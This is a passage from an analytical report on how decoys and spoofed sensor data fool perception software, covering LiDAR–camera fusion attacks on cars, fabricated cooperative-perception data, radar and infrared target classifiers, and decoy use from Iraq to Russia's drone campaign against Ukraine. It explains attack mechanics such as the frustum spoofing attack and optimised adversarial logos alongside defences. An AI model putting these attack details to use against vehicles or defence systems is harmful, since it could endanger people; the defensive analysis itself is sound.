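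Jin and colleagues found that random distance errors generally affected three camera-LiDAR systems less than two LiDAR-only ones. The least robust camera-LiDAR system combined the two sensors' candidate detections only at the end of processing. The experiment tested noise in the positions of real objects, which still appeared in the camera images, so it does not show that fusion would reject a false object.

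The frustum attack, which Hallyburton and colleagues described in 2022, gets around a rule that the camera must confirm every LiDAR object. The attacker injects false LiDAR points in the same direction as a real car but nearer or farther away. A camera shows a car's direction well but its distance poorly, so it still confirms a car in that direction, and the fused system may accept the false distance. If the real car is 40 metres ahead and the false points are at 15 metres, the vehicle under attack may brake for the false object.

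To catch this, the system needs a second measurement of distance, which radar or a pair of cameras could provide. The car's apparent size in the image also helps, since a car at 15 metres should look more than two and a half times as wide as the same car at 40. The frustum attack works because the second sensor cannot measure distance, so adding another sensor with the same limitation would not help much.

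Yahia and colleagues point out that a simple consistency check would discard a real obstacle that a LiDAR detects clearly but a camera may miss in the dark. Suppose that on an unlit road the LiDAR detects 98 per cent of obstacles and the camera 70 per cent, and that their misses are independent. A rule that requires both sensors to detect an obstacle would keep only 69 per cent of real obstacles. A rule that accepts a detection from either would keep over 99 per cent, but it would also accept any false object that either sensor detected.

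A better rule takes into account how much the camera's silence means. In another invented example, the LiDAR reports an object that is equally likely to be real or false, and the camera reports nothing. In daylight the camera misses 2 per cent of real obstacles and shows nothing for 99 per cent of phantoms. The chance that the object is real is then:

0.02 / (0.02 + 0.99) = 2 per cent

At night, when the camera misses 30 per cent of real obstacles, the chance that the obstacle is real is 23 per cent. If hitting an obstacle is 100 times as bad as stopping for nothing, the car should stop whenever this chance exceeds 1 per cent. It should therefore stop in both cases, so the attack succeeds even though the camera correctly shows an empty road.

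This seriously limits fusion as a defence against false obstacles. The second sensor has to be extremely reliable before its failure to detect an obstacle can justify driving on. The car can make a wrong decision less harmful by slowing down while it collects more measurements, as Yahia and colleagues suggest. That helps against a brief phantom, although the attacker may only want the car to slow down repeatedly.

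### Fabricated objects in shared data

In cooperative perception, vehicles share sensor data so that a driver or a self-driving system can learn about, for example, a pedestrian behind a parked lorry. A malicious participant can add a false object to this data without transmitting a laser pulse or a radar echo. As with false ship and aircraft broadcasts, the receiver has to determine whether a message is true. A digital signature can show which vehicle sent the data, but it can't show that the data is accurate.

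The form of the shared data affects what the attacker can do. If vehicles share lists of objects, the attacker can add a car by adding one entry. If they share point clouds, the attacker must create a plausible set of points, which the receiver can check for impossible shadows and densities. Some systems share the intermediate output of a neural network, which takes less bandwidth than a point cloud but is harder to check because its numbers do not correspond directly to positions on the road.

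*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Qingzhao Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes that vehicles also exchange maps of which areas their own sensors show to be occupied or empty. A LiDAR beam that reaches a wall has passed through empty space on the way. If one vehicle reports a car where another vehicle's beams passed freely, at least one of the reports must be wrong. CARLO uses the same physical fact, but this check uses a view from another position, so the attacker cannot satisfy it just by adding more points.

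The check needs an honest vehicle with a clear view of the object's reported position. If each nearby vehicle has an independent 60 per cent chance of such a view, one vehicle can check 60 per cent of the fabricated objects, and three together can check 94 per cent. An informed attacker would put the object where no other vehicle can see. Shared data is most useful in those places, so ignoring all unconfirmed objects would remove much of the reason for sharing.

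Reports from uncompromised vehicles can also disagree. If a message is a tenth of a second old, a car travelling at 15 metres a second has moved 1.5 metres since the measurement, and errors in the vehicles' own positions add to the difference. Because the system has to tolerate disagreements of this size, an attacker could make small changes to real objects without being detected, but it would be much harder to hide the addition of a false car in an empty lane. When only two vehicles can observe a location and their reports conflict, the system can detect the conflict but can't determine which report is wrong from the comparison alone.

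## Tests of learned target recognition on decoys and unfamiliar objects

A dummy tank returns a genuine radar echo, so checks on where a signal came from cannot expose it. The software has to identify the kind of object from the measurements. Most programs that do this are classifiers trained on examples to assign labels from a fixed list, and researchers usually test them on more examples of the same kinds of object.

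### Why a classifier gives a decoy a target's label

Much of the public research on recognising vehicles by radar uses MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a collection of radar images from the US military. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets for Robust Automatic Target Detection* (2024) lists its ten classes, which include the T-72 tank, the BMP-2 infantry vehicle, the ZIL-131 lorry and the D7 bulldozer. A classifier trained on them computes a raw score for each class, then typically converts the scores into percentages that add up to 100:

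confidence in a class = exp(score for that class) / sum of exp(score) over all classes

The list has no entry for an inflatable rocket launcher or for "none of these", so the software still divides 100 per cent among the listed classes and reports the one with the largest share. If the launcher scores 5 for the lorry class and 0 for every other class, the software reports a lorry with 94 per cent confidence.

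That figure only compares the lorry with the other nine classes, and does not measure how closely the object resembles the lorries in the training data. In a simple classifier, scores grow in proportion to an object's distance from the boundary between classes. An object twice as far out would score 10 for the lorry, and the confidence would rise to 99.96 per cent, even if it were less like any real lorry. The confidence also depends only on the differences between scores, not on their overall level. With two classes, scores of 12 and 7 give the same 99.3 per cent confidence as scores of 2 and −3.

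*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, reports this kind of error with an ordinary car. The researchers filmed a Jeep from a drone and ran the video through three detectors, none of which had a class for Jeeps. Two labelled it a vehicle, which was reasonable, but the third often labelled it a building. All three located the Jeep in most frames, so the third detector had found the object but given it the wrong label.

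The software's ability to detect a decoy depends on its training data and its sensors. A crude decoy may produce measurements unlike anything in the training data, and a method that recognises unfamiliar objects might catch it. A defender who has captured some decoys can also train the model on them, with "decoy" as another label like "lorry". Neither method works on a decoy that matches the target in every channel the sensors measure, because the total variation distance between their measurement distributions is then zero.

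### Radar images of vehicles

MSTAR images come from synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which combines echoes collected along an aircraft's path into a picture of the ground. MSTAR has been a standard benchmark for three decades, according to *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026). The RAND study cites classifiers that label more than 99 per cent of MSTAR images correctly.

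Accuracy on the usual MSTAR test is almost no guide to how a classifier handles decoys. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) divides radar recognition into detection, discrimination and recognition. The MSTAR test covers only recognition, because each image is already cropped around one vehicle. Every image shows one of the ten vehicles the classifier has to tell apart, so the test cannot measure false alarms, and a classifier could score 99 per cent while labelling every dummy as a tank.

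Each crop also includes some of the ground around the vehicle, which a classifier may learn to use as a clue. A dummy placed where a real tank would stand could then be more likely to fool it. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which presents a larger dataset intended to succeed MSTAR, says that many algorithms have reached peak performance on the usual tests. It argues that results on MSTAR cannot show that the recognition problem is solved, because the data were recorded under ideal conditions.

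Accuracy falls when the training and test images differ more. Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, trained a model on images from two radar simulators and tested it on the real MSTAR images. It labelled almost 88 per cent correctly, so it made about twelve times as many errors as a classifier with 99 per cent accuracy. The test used the same ten vehicles as the training, so the distribution shift came only from the difference between simulated and real radar. Some earlier tests of simulated training data were easier. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out that the vehicles' equipment and the positions of their moving parts were almost identical in the training and test images. An enemy's tank may differ from its training images because its turret is turned and its hull carries extra equipment.

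Zhang and colleagues at RAND tested a harder task, in which a detector had to find and identify MSTAR vehicles pasted into larger radar scenes. It reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 57 per cent, a score that accounts for both missed objects and false detections. The researchers then simulated small metal reflectors, which appear as bright spots in radar images. Reflectors in the middle of the vehicles lowered the score to 32 per cent, but reflectors scattered at random over the scene had no effect.

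The scattered reflectors were the most decoy-like objects in these radar tests. If the detector had confidently reported many of them as vehicles, the score should have fallen. A bright spot alone was apparently a poor decoy for this model, although a dummy with a vehicle's shape might work better.

### Infrared images and moving parts

Infrared tests leave a similar gap on decoys. In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of TNO, a Dutch research organisation, trained a detector on visible and infrared video of nine vehicles, including a T-72, a pickup truck and an SUV. They added a faint computed pattern to the images to hide the vehicles from the detector. A pattern computed at a range of 1,500 metres typically cut the detector's mean average precision (mAP) at other ranges by more than 95 per cent, and a pattern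 computed from two vehicles worked equally well on the other seven. The attack is white-box, meaning it needs access to the detector's internals, and it also needs access to the video. The researchers mention attacks that create ghost objects, but they tested only hiding, and their video contained no decoys.

TechRadar's *China claims its AI missile system can track F-22 and F-35* (2026) describes a Chinese model that recognises stealth aircraft by the heat of their engines. It was over 90 per cent accurate on simulated heat signatures, and flares reportedly did not fool it. DW describes a Chinese submarine-hunting system that is supposed to cope with decoys. It located its target in about 95 per cent of computer simulations. Neither percentage is a false-alarm rate, and a system that treated every flare or sonar decoy as a real target could still recognise most of the real ones.

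Radar can also examine how an object's parts move. The frequency of an echo shifts in proportion to the speed of whatever reflected it:

frequency shift = 2 × speed towards the radar / wavelength

If a radar has a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a drone approaching it at 15 metres a second shifts the echo's frequency by 1,000 hertz. The drone's propeller tips may move at 100 metres a second relative to its body, which spreads part of the echo over a further 6,700 hertz in each direction. A bird's wing moving at 5 metres a second spreads it by only about 330 hertz. These additional shifts are called micro-Doppler. A classifier can learn their patterns from images of how the frequencies change over time.

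Micro-Doppler can distinguish a kite with a metal reflector from a drone, but not an empty drone with real propellers from an armed one. A classifier trained only on drones and birds would also have to label the kite as one or the other. The measurement also takes time. A gull that beats its wings three times a second takes a third of a second to complete one beat, so watching 100 candidates in turn for that long would take a radar 33 seconds. An attacker could therefore use crude decoys to occupy the radar even if it identified every one correctly.

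In March 2026, several outlets reported that China had a radar with AI that could separate decoy drones from real threats. The claim comes from a South China Morning Post interview with Xu Jin, chief engineer at a state-owned radar institute, according to DroneXL (2026). Xu said that an AI algorithm had given an "unexpected boost" to the detection of large numbers of low-flying drones, but called the AI technology "not yet mature". NextGenDefense adds that a second technology, inverse synthetic aperture radar, could help operators distinguish real drones from decoys with similar flight profiles. Focus' *Сигнал для США*, a Ukrainian report on the interview, describes it as a way to examine a drone from several angles. None of the three accounts gives the number of decoys tested, the accuracy or the false-alarm rate.

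The claim became firmer as others repeated it. A Royal Australian Air Force discussion page cites reports suggesting that AI has improved the detection of swarms and decoys. AI increased the share of time a radar kept track of its target from 70–80 per cent to over 99 per cent, according to another radar report in the South China Morning Post. But that test was of jamming, and the radar came from a different institute.

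The technology Xu described is plausible for some decoys. As a drone turns relative to the radar, its parts move towards or away from the radar at slightly different speeds, and the software uses the resulting frequency shifts to form an image. The finest detail across the line of sight is:

detail = wavelength / (2 × angle turned, in radians)

At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, a 3-degree turn gives a resolution of about 29 centimetres, so a drone 2.5 metres wide would span roughly nine points. That might be enough to reveal a decoy with the wrong shape.

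### Objects that only software takes for a target

Some decoys do not need to resemble the target at all. Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020), in *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, created logos that look ordinary to a person but that a detector reports as traffic signs. They used an existing program that turns a list of random numbers into a logo, and searched for a list that produced the error. The search minimised:

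loss = missing-sign term + κ × unnaturalness term

The missing-sign term falls as the detector becomes more confident that the picture contains the chosen kind of sign. The weight κ controls how much importance the search gives to a natural appearance. The unnaturalness term compares the numbers in the list with the standard normal distribution that the logo program learned to expect:

unnaturalness = (average² + standard deviation² − 1) / 2 − log(standard deviation)

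This value is zero when the list's average is 0 and its standard deviation is 1, and it rises as the list moves away from those values and the logos begin to look strange. The search also varied each logo's position, size and brightness so that the logo would still work after printing. The search succeeded when the detector's confidence exceeded 90 per cent five times in a row.

Kotuliak and colleagues report that the printed logos worked from different camera positions, and that logos computed for one detector also fooled others trained on the same data. If a system limits how many detections it keeps, a few logos with such high scores could displace real objects. The result also shows that giving a classifier a "none of these" option is not enough to prevent false detections, because a traffic-sign detector already rejects most of each image, yet the logos still fooled it.

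In separate work, TNO has designed camouflage in the colours of military netting that can make a detector report many false objects at low confidence. A higher threshold would remove them, but half-hidden real vehicles often have low scores too. Suppose three such vehicles and 40 false objects all score between 0.3 and 0.4. At a threshold of 0.25, a reviewer has 43 detections to check, and at 0.5 the reviewer sees none of the vehicles. The false objects only need scores that overlap with those of the vehicles the camouflage is meant to hide, so they do not have to be convincing.

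Conspicuous patterns may be easier to deal with. Van Etten, in *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, a study for the US technology investor In-Q-Tel, trained a detector to find the patterns themselves. He pasted ten published patterns into satellite images and tested the detector on 1,029 images. It achieved an F1 score of 0.999, where:

F1 = 2 × correct detections / (2 × correct detections + false detections + misses)

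This amounts to about two errors for every thousand patterns correctly detected. Van Etten argues that if software can find the patterns this easily, it matters little whether they confuse an aircraft detector. But the same ten patterns appeared in both training and testing, so the result resembles recognition of decoys that have already been captured. It does not show that the detector would notice a new pattern, especially one that looks like an ordinary logo. Van Etten left the question of whether less conspicuous patterns could escape detection to later work.

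In the RAND study, Zhang and colleagues put printed patterns on the Jeep and on the ground beside its route. The patterns had reduced detection to nearly zero in digital tests, but outdoors they stopped working once the drone was above about 30 metres, because the camera could no longer resolve their details. For surveillance from a great distance, a pattern might have to be at least as large as a football field. This limit would also apply to patterns that create false objects, which makes a dummy vehicle more practical against aircraft and satellites.

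Other parts of the study are harder to apply to decoys, because it examined hiding and left decoys to future work. One of its arguments is that hiding has to succeed almost all the time. In video at 30 frames a second, a vehicle hidden by a pattern in 99 per cent of frames would still be detected once every 3.3 seconds on average, often enough to track it. A false object, by contrast, has to be detected repeatedly if the tracker requires, say, five detections in a row. If frames are independent, a pattern that produces a false detection in half of all frames would meet that requirement only 3 per cent of the time, while a dummy detected in 95 per cent of frames would meet it 77 per cent of the time.

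Zhang and colleagues also propose analysing each image at several scales, so that a pattern that hides a vehicle at one scale fails at another. A person can check images where the results differ between scales. However, this approach could make the system more vulnerable to false objects. Suppose a pattern has an independent 20 per cent chance of creating a false object at each of three scales. If a detection at any scale raises an alarm, the chance of a false alarm rises to 49 per cent. If an alarm requires detections at two or more scales, the chance falls to 10 per cent, but the defender becomes more likely to miss a hidden vehicle. Referring every difference to a person would help an attacker who wants to overload the reviewers.

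Zhang and colleagues call reflectors a poor way to hide a vehicle, partly because reflectors attract attention and may lead the defender to send another sensor or ask for a human review. That attention helps an attacker who wants to waste the defender's time. They also note that large numbers of false positives would occupy the defender's staff until the defender had to ignore the AI system.

### How software rejects the unfamiliar

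Out-of-distribution detection flags an object that is unlike the training data. Open-set recognition does this and also labels the familiar objects. *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) defines the task with K labels for the known classes and one more, K + 1, for everything else. *Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) uses the same idea to recognise drones by their radio signals.

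The software first needs a score for how unfamiliar an object is. The classifier's confidence is the simplest choice, but *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, notes that this relies on unknown objects getting low probabilities, and that some computed images get high ones. An alternative is the energy score, which keeps the overall level of the raw scores that the percentages discard:

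energy = −log(sum of exp(score) over all classes)

The two objects that received 99.3 per cent confidence have energies of about −12 and −2. If familiar objects usually have energies near −12, the second object is suspicious despite having the same confidence score.

OpenMax, an early method for neural networks, uses distance to identify unfamiliar objects. It averages the network's internal responses to the training images in each class, then uses the images farthest from that average to estimate how far away a genuine member can be. When a new object is beyond that distance, OpenMax moves part of its score from the known class to "unknown". Other methods, which *Energy-Based Open-Set Active Learning for Object Classification* (2026) reviews, try to reconstruct the object from what the model has learned and treat a large error as a sign of unfamiliarity.

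The defender then chooses a threshold, using measurements of known targets to set it so that, for example, 95 per cent of them pass. But without examples of future decoys, the defender cannot calculate what share of those will also pass.

*HOpenCls* (2025) tries to fill this gap with unlabelled images collected where the classifier will operate. It was developed for hyperspectral images, which record many narrow bands of light. The unlabelled images are a mixture of known and unknown objects, and simple subtraction can separate their effects. Suppose 90 per cent of the objects belong to known classes, the classifier rejects 5 per cent of known objects, and it rejects 13 per cent of the mixture. The share of unknown objects it rejects is then:

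(0.13 − 0.9 × 0.05) / 0.1 = 85 per cent

The defender gets this estimate without labelling any unknown objects, but must also estimate the share of known objects in the mixture. An enemy controls part of that mixture, however, and if new weapons appear in the unlabelled images, training the classifier to reject unknown objects will also teach it to reject those weapons.

Finally, the system has to handle unfamiliar objects, either by rejecting them or by referring them to a person. *MVT* (2025), a paper on labelling land cover in overhead images, describes detectors that flag unknown objects and add them as new classes once someone has labelled them. It argues that open-set methods reduce overconfident false positives. Unlike decoys, however, the unknown objects in land-cover mapping are not designed to resemble a known class.

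### Rejecting new weapons along with decoys

The main objection to software that ignores unfamiliar objects is that such an object may be a real weapon. This is quite likely in a military setting, since armies modify their vehicles and introduce new ones. An enemy who knows that the software does this also has a reason to change the appearance of real weapons.

A written rule can create the same weakness. In *如何让“仿生鸟”现形* ("How to expose 'bionic birds'"), an article in the Chinese military's newspaper, 廖 and 唐 (2026) explain that many radars ignore small targets below a certain speed to reduce false alarms, and that drones that look and fly like birds exploit this. The filter works as designed, but it can also exclude weapons built to meet its criteria.

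In an invented example, an attacker sends 50 real weapons and 200 crude decoys. The software accepts 95 per cent of familiar weapons, 60 per cent of modified ones and 20 per cent of decoys, and sets the rest aside as unfamiliar.

| Modified weapons among the 50 | Weapons accepted | Weapons set aside | Decoys accepted | All objects set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5 | 2.5 | 40 | 162.5 |
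| 20 | 40.5 | 9.5 | 40 | 169.5 |
| All 50 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 180 |

If the defender discards every object set aside, the number of weapons lost rises from 2.5 to 20 when the enemy modifies all of them. Sending these objects to a reviewer avoids the losses but takes 81 to 90 minutes at 30 seconds per object. The number of objects set aside barely changes when the enemy modifies the weapons, so counting those objects would give little warning.

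Checking a random sample would give more warning. Looking at 20 of the 180 objects in the last row would take ten minutes and give the reviewer a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one real weapon. The reviewer could then examine the rest or change the threshold. This works only if the reviewer can recognise a modified weapon in the available images, and the warning may come too late for weapons already in the air.

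The defender can also look for a feature that the enemy cannot easily change. 廖 and 唐 suggest following up a radar detection with visible and infrared cameras, and listening for the steady frequencies of an electric motor, which a bird does not produce. However, they report that one type of flapping drone makes 39 decibels of noise or less, so it would be hard to hear from far away. They also mention Chinese research on distinguishing birds from drones by how their materials polarise light. They give no detection or false-alarm rates.

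MSTAR could provide a fairer test of open-set methods than accuracy on familiar vehicles. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes the dataset's standard test conditions, which include versions of the T-72 and BMP-2 that differ from those in the training data. Researchers could train on seven of the ten vehicles, including the T-72 and BMP-2, then measure how often the software accepts the different versions of those two and how often it rejects the three vehicles it has never seen. A method that rejects both groups is of little use to an air force. This test would not cover dummies, which would need radar images of their own.

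### Retraining on captured decoys

A defender who has examples of a decoy can train the model to recognise it. In the RAND experiment with simulated reflectors on vehicles, retraining raised the mAP from 32 to 56 per cent, almost back to the original 57. Zhang and colleagues conclude that once a defender has discovered a particular attack, updating the model against it is often trivial.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that developing a countermeasure to an attack takes days to weeks, installing new software hours, and training personnel weeks. Noticing the attack can take much longer. They give no fixed time for this because it depends on luck, spot checks and statistical warnings. A decoy that nobody hits or inspects may stay in the records as a real target, and training a model on those records would reinforce the error.

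The defender may also have very few examples. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) reports 63.5 per cent accuracy in recognising six classes of aircraft from ten radar images of each. Random guessing would give 17 per cent, so ten images help, but more than a third of the answers were still wrong. Simulation can supply more images. *Training Deep Learning Models with Hybrid Datasets* describes radar images simulated from a three-dimensional model at every half degree around a vehicle and from three heights. A full circle would give 2,160 images per vehicle, so one captured decoy might be enough to build a large training set. Camus and colleagues' 88 per cent accuracy suggests that a model trained this way would still make a fair number of errors on real images.

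The enemy can change the decoy while the defender is still updating the model. Suppose each update takes three weeks, and earlier training does not help with the next design. If the design changes every eight weeks, the model is up to date 62.5 per cent of the time. If it changes every four weeks, this falls to 25 per cent, and if it changes every three weeks or less, the model is always out of date. In practice some training would probably carry over, since a new dummy may be made of the same material as the last one or lack the same moving parts.

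The enemy can also make real weapons look more like the decoy. A model trained on captured decoys will tend to label these weapons as decoys, and a system that ignores everything with that label will miss them. Retraining is safer if it relies on a difference that matters to the weapon's function, such as the heat of a running engine, rather than on paint colour or a visible seam.

A fixed set of images is not enough to test a system against an opponent who adapts in these ways. DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception) in 2019 to develop defences against deceptive inputs and better ways to evaluate them. The programme produced Armory, public software that runs different attacks and defences under the same conditions. DARPA's later SABER programme aims to build a team that attacks AI in military systems under more realistic conditions.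 Such a team could alter its decoys and the real vehicles between trials without telling the defenders. It would need to record how many decoys the system accepted as real, how many real vehicles it rejected and how long each round of retraining took.

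## The record from wars, exercises and missile-defence tests

Wrecks, photographs and captured equipment can prove that an army used decoys but rarely show what the decoys achieved. The side that deployed them has a reason to claim they worked, the side that fired at them has a reason to claim it hit real targets, and neither usually publishes how its sensors and software classified each object. The most informative cases are the few in which someone later went to count the real losses.

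### Radar decoys launched from aircraft

In the 1970s, a US company developed the Samson, an unpowered glider that an aircraft releases to imitate another aircraft on enemy radar. Israel imported 500 and then produced its own. It used them in Lebanon in 1982, when its air force destroyed most of Syria's anti-aircraft missile batteries there in a single day. A battery that responds to a decoy uses up missiles and has to switch on its radar, which shows the attacker where the battery is.

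The US Navy bought about 2,000 Samsons and introduced an improved version, the Tactical Air-Launched Decoy (TALD), in 1987. The TALD can imitate a fighter's speed and manoeuvres, and a reflector can make its radar echo as large as a bomber's. On the first night of the 1991 war against Iraq, US aircraft launched more than 100 TALDs. Iraqi crews turned on many of their radars, and missiles that home in on radar transmissions destroyed most of the radars that were turned on.

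Real aircraft were also attacking Iraq that night, so crews would have turned on some radars anyway, and nobody can say how many they turned on only because of the TALDs. The crews' main problem was that they had to transmit before they could examine an object closely enough to reject it, and better recognition software would not have solved that.

### Counting the wrecks in Iraq and Kosovo

During the same war, coalition aircraft hunted the lorries from which Iraq launched Scud missiles. Aircrews reported destroying about 80 of these mobile launchers, more than twice as many as US intelligence believed Iraq had. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), a study commissioned by the US Air Force, found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any. It concluded that most of the objects they hit were decoys, or vehicles such as tanker lorries that looked like launchers on infrared and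 radar.

The survey doesn't show how many of the 80 were decoys, since an ordinary tanker lorry produces the same false positive. Decoys were only part of the problem, because launch crews also drove away soon after firing. Aircrews on patrol saw 42 launches but got into a position to attack only eight times.

In 1999, NATO bombed Yugoslav forces for 78 days during the Kosovo war. US officials announced the results as the campaign ended, and NATO published a lower estimate that September. In *The Kosovo Cover-Up* (2000), Barry and Thomas of Newsweek reported the findings of a US Air Force team that had searched Kosovo on foot and by helicopter.

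| Equipment | US claim, June 1999 | NATO assessment, September 1999 | Destroyed, according to the ground survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 120 | 93 | 14 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 220 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | 450 | 389 | 20 |

The survey total is about 7 per cent of the June claim. Barry and Thomas added that the team found evidence for only 58 of the 744 strikes that NATO had counted as confirmed. US and NATO officials disputed the conclusion, arguing that the Yugoslav army had time to remove damaged vehicles before the team arrived and that the September assessment also used cockpit video, satellite images and other evidence. The wreck count is therefore a minimum, and the June figures were almost certainly too high.

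Decoys cannot explain the whole difference. Some bombs missed, some pilots hit vehicles that others had already destroyed, and some damaged vehicles could be repaired. The decoys also varied in quality. Robitaille (2025), writing for Finabel, an organisation of European army commanders, notes that the Serbian army used decoys, including inflatable bridges, and placed some of them where there were no roads or other infrastructure. A filter that compared detections with a map could have rejected a bridge with no road to it, however realistic it looked from the air.

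Strike records as unreliable as these would also put decoys into a model's training data with the label "tank".

### Russia's Gerbera and Parodiya drones

The largest current record comes from Russia's air attacks on Ukraine. Reuters' *Russia uses cheap drones to locate Ukraine's air defences* (2024) described two new types of drone that had appeared in five attacks that July. A Ukrainian intelligence official said Russia used them to find air defences, to film damage and as decoys. The best-known decoy drones are the Gerbera, made largely of foam and plywood, and the Parodiya. Both imitate the Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone that Russia now builds as the Geran.

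The Parodiya is much smaller than the armed Shahed drone, but according to Glavnoe's *Even Russian decoy drones contain Western electronics* (2024), its Luneburg lens gives it a similar radar trace. The lens is a ball that focuses incoming radio waves onto a reflective surface at the back, which returns them toward their source. A small drone without a lens scatters most of the energy elsewhere, so the lens strengthens the echo, and a radar that judges size by echo strength will overestimate the drone's size. Detection range increases less than echo strength, because echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance. A drone that returns 16 times as much energy is detectable at twice the distance.

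A Parodiya's lens does not change the drone's heat, sound or outline, so a camera or microphone could still reveal that it is a decoy. But the defender would need one of these sensors close enough to each drone, often at night and with hundreds of drones in the air.

Estimates of the decoys' share of Russian drones have varied. Glavnoe reports that decoys made up about half of the more than 2,000 drones Russia used in October 2024. ABC News' *Operation False Target*, an Associated Press investigation, counted at least 1,889 drones that month. UNITED24 Media's *Inside Russia's Parodiya Decoy Drone* reports that Yurii Ihnat, a Ukrainian air force spokesman, put the decoys' share at up to 50 per cent.

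The figures become more consistent from 8 September 2025, when official Ukrainian sources began publishing the approximate number of armed drones in each attack. Anokhin (2026) compiled them by month in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* for the Institute for Science and International Security, a US research organisation. The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation, reports that about 63 per cent of the drones in February 2026 were Shaheds and the rest mostly decoys. The institute's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026) gives figures for April.

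The share of decoys in October 2026 has to be worked out from two counts. Kyiv Independent's *Russia adapts decoy drone for one-way attacks* quotes Ihnat as saying that Russia launched more than 4,000 jet-powered drones and 4,740 propeller-driven ones. UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026) gives the General Staff's figure of 6,473 armed Shaheds of all kinds. The remaining drones, about 2,270, were decoys and any other types.

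| Month | Drones launched | Decoys and other types | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 5,643 | 2,398 | 42% | Anokhin |
| October 2025 | 5,298 | 2,235 | 42% | Anokhin |
| November 2025 | 5,447 | 2,092 | 38% | Anokhin |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 2,066 | 40% | Anokhin |
| February 2026 | 5,059 | About 1,870 | 37% | Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | 2,248 | 34% | Institute for Science and International Security |
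| October 2026 | Over 8,740 | About 2,270 | 26% | Kyiv Independent, UA.News |

The share fell by more than a third in a year, but the number of decoys and other types hardly changed. Russia seems to have kept sending about 2,000 a month while adding armed drones, many of them jet-powered. Other estimates for 2026 are slightly higher. Militarnyi's *OSINT* (2026) gives 30 to 40 per cent for May, and Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* (2026) gives 35 to 40 per cent for large attacks.

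### Whether the decoys helped armed drones get through

If decoys overload Ukraine's defences, a larger share of armed drones should hit targets when more decoys accompany them. By Anokhin's count, the share of all drones that hit a target rose from 3.4 per cent in January 2025 to 17.3 per cent in December. *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* (2025), from the US think tank CSIS, links a hit rate close to 20 per cent to Russia's saturation strategy.

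But the decoys' share fell from about half in late 2024, when few drones got through, to about 40 per cent a year later, when the hit rate was higher. Anokhin says the most important factor in the higher hit rate was the constant use of large numbers of drones, which depletes the defences. He says the rate also rose because Russia fitted antennas that resist jamming, added cameras and radio links so that operators could steer round the defences, and attacked more places near the front or the border, which shortened the flights.

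In each of four overnight attacks in December, Russia launched between 465 and 653 drones, together with missiles. Subtracting these attacks from his total for the month gives the following comparison.

| | Four mass attacks | Rest of December |
|---|---|---|
| Drones launched | 2,272 | 2,859 |
| Share of decoys | 44% | 37% |
| Hits | 172 | 714 |
| Hits per 100 drones | 7.6 | 25 |
| Hits per 100 armed drones | 14 | 40 |

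An armed drone was about a third as likely to hit its target on the nights with the most drones and the highest share of decoys. Anokhin finds the same pattern at other times in 2025. In some attacks with 100 to 200 drones a day, 40 to 50 per cent of all drones hit something, while in some of the largest attacks only 5 per cent did.

This doesn't show that decoys are useless. The largest attacks often go deep into Ukraine, which gives the defenders longer to shoot, and these attacks may be aimed at better-protected targets. According to Anokhin, the drones' more important purpose in these attacks is to exhaust the air defences so that the much more expensive missiles get through. A fair test would compare how many missiles hit their targets with different numbers of decoys, in the same region and against similar targets, but his tables count only drones.

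Interception rates are even less useful for judging decoys. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung reports that Ukraine stopped 81 per cent of drones in December, but that total includes decoys, which cause little damage if they get through. Anokhin's figures imply 29 hits for every 100 armed drones in the same month. The two figures are compatible. If 40 per cent of the drones were decoys, a defender who stopped every decoy and 70 per cent of the armed drones would report an overall rate of 82 per cent.

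UNN's *The General Staff reported how many Russian aerial targets were shot down* covers 22 to 28 November 2026, when Russia launched more than 1,900 drones and Ukraine stopped about 83 per cent. The report gives an interception rate of 77 per cent for jet-powered Shaheds but combines ordinary Shaheds, Gerberas and Parodiyas in a single rate of 91 per cent, so it does not show how many of the armed propeller-driven drones got through.

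### How Ukraine responded, and how the decoys changed

In the spring of 2026, Ukraine responded by flying more interceptor drones, which are so cheap that a decoy may cost more than the interceptor used against it. *How the battle for Ukraine's skies changed in 2026* (2026), Censor.NET's summary of data from the Ukrainian outlet Texty, reports that interceptor drones flew almost 55 per cent more sorties in March 2026 than in February. In May, interceptors destroyed more than 3,500 drones of various types.

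Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones. It launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and Ukraine's overall success rate fell. In October, according to UA.News, Ukraine stopped 89 per cent of ordinary Shaheds but only 66 per cent of the jet-powered ones.

The jets probably also make the older decoys less useful. A Gerbera flies at about the speed of a propeller-driven Shahed, and no reflector can make it appear to fly at 600 kilometres an hour. A defender who prioritises fast objects can leave the decoys until later. The decoys can still hide the slower Shaheds, and in October nearly half of the propeller-driven drones were decoys or other types.

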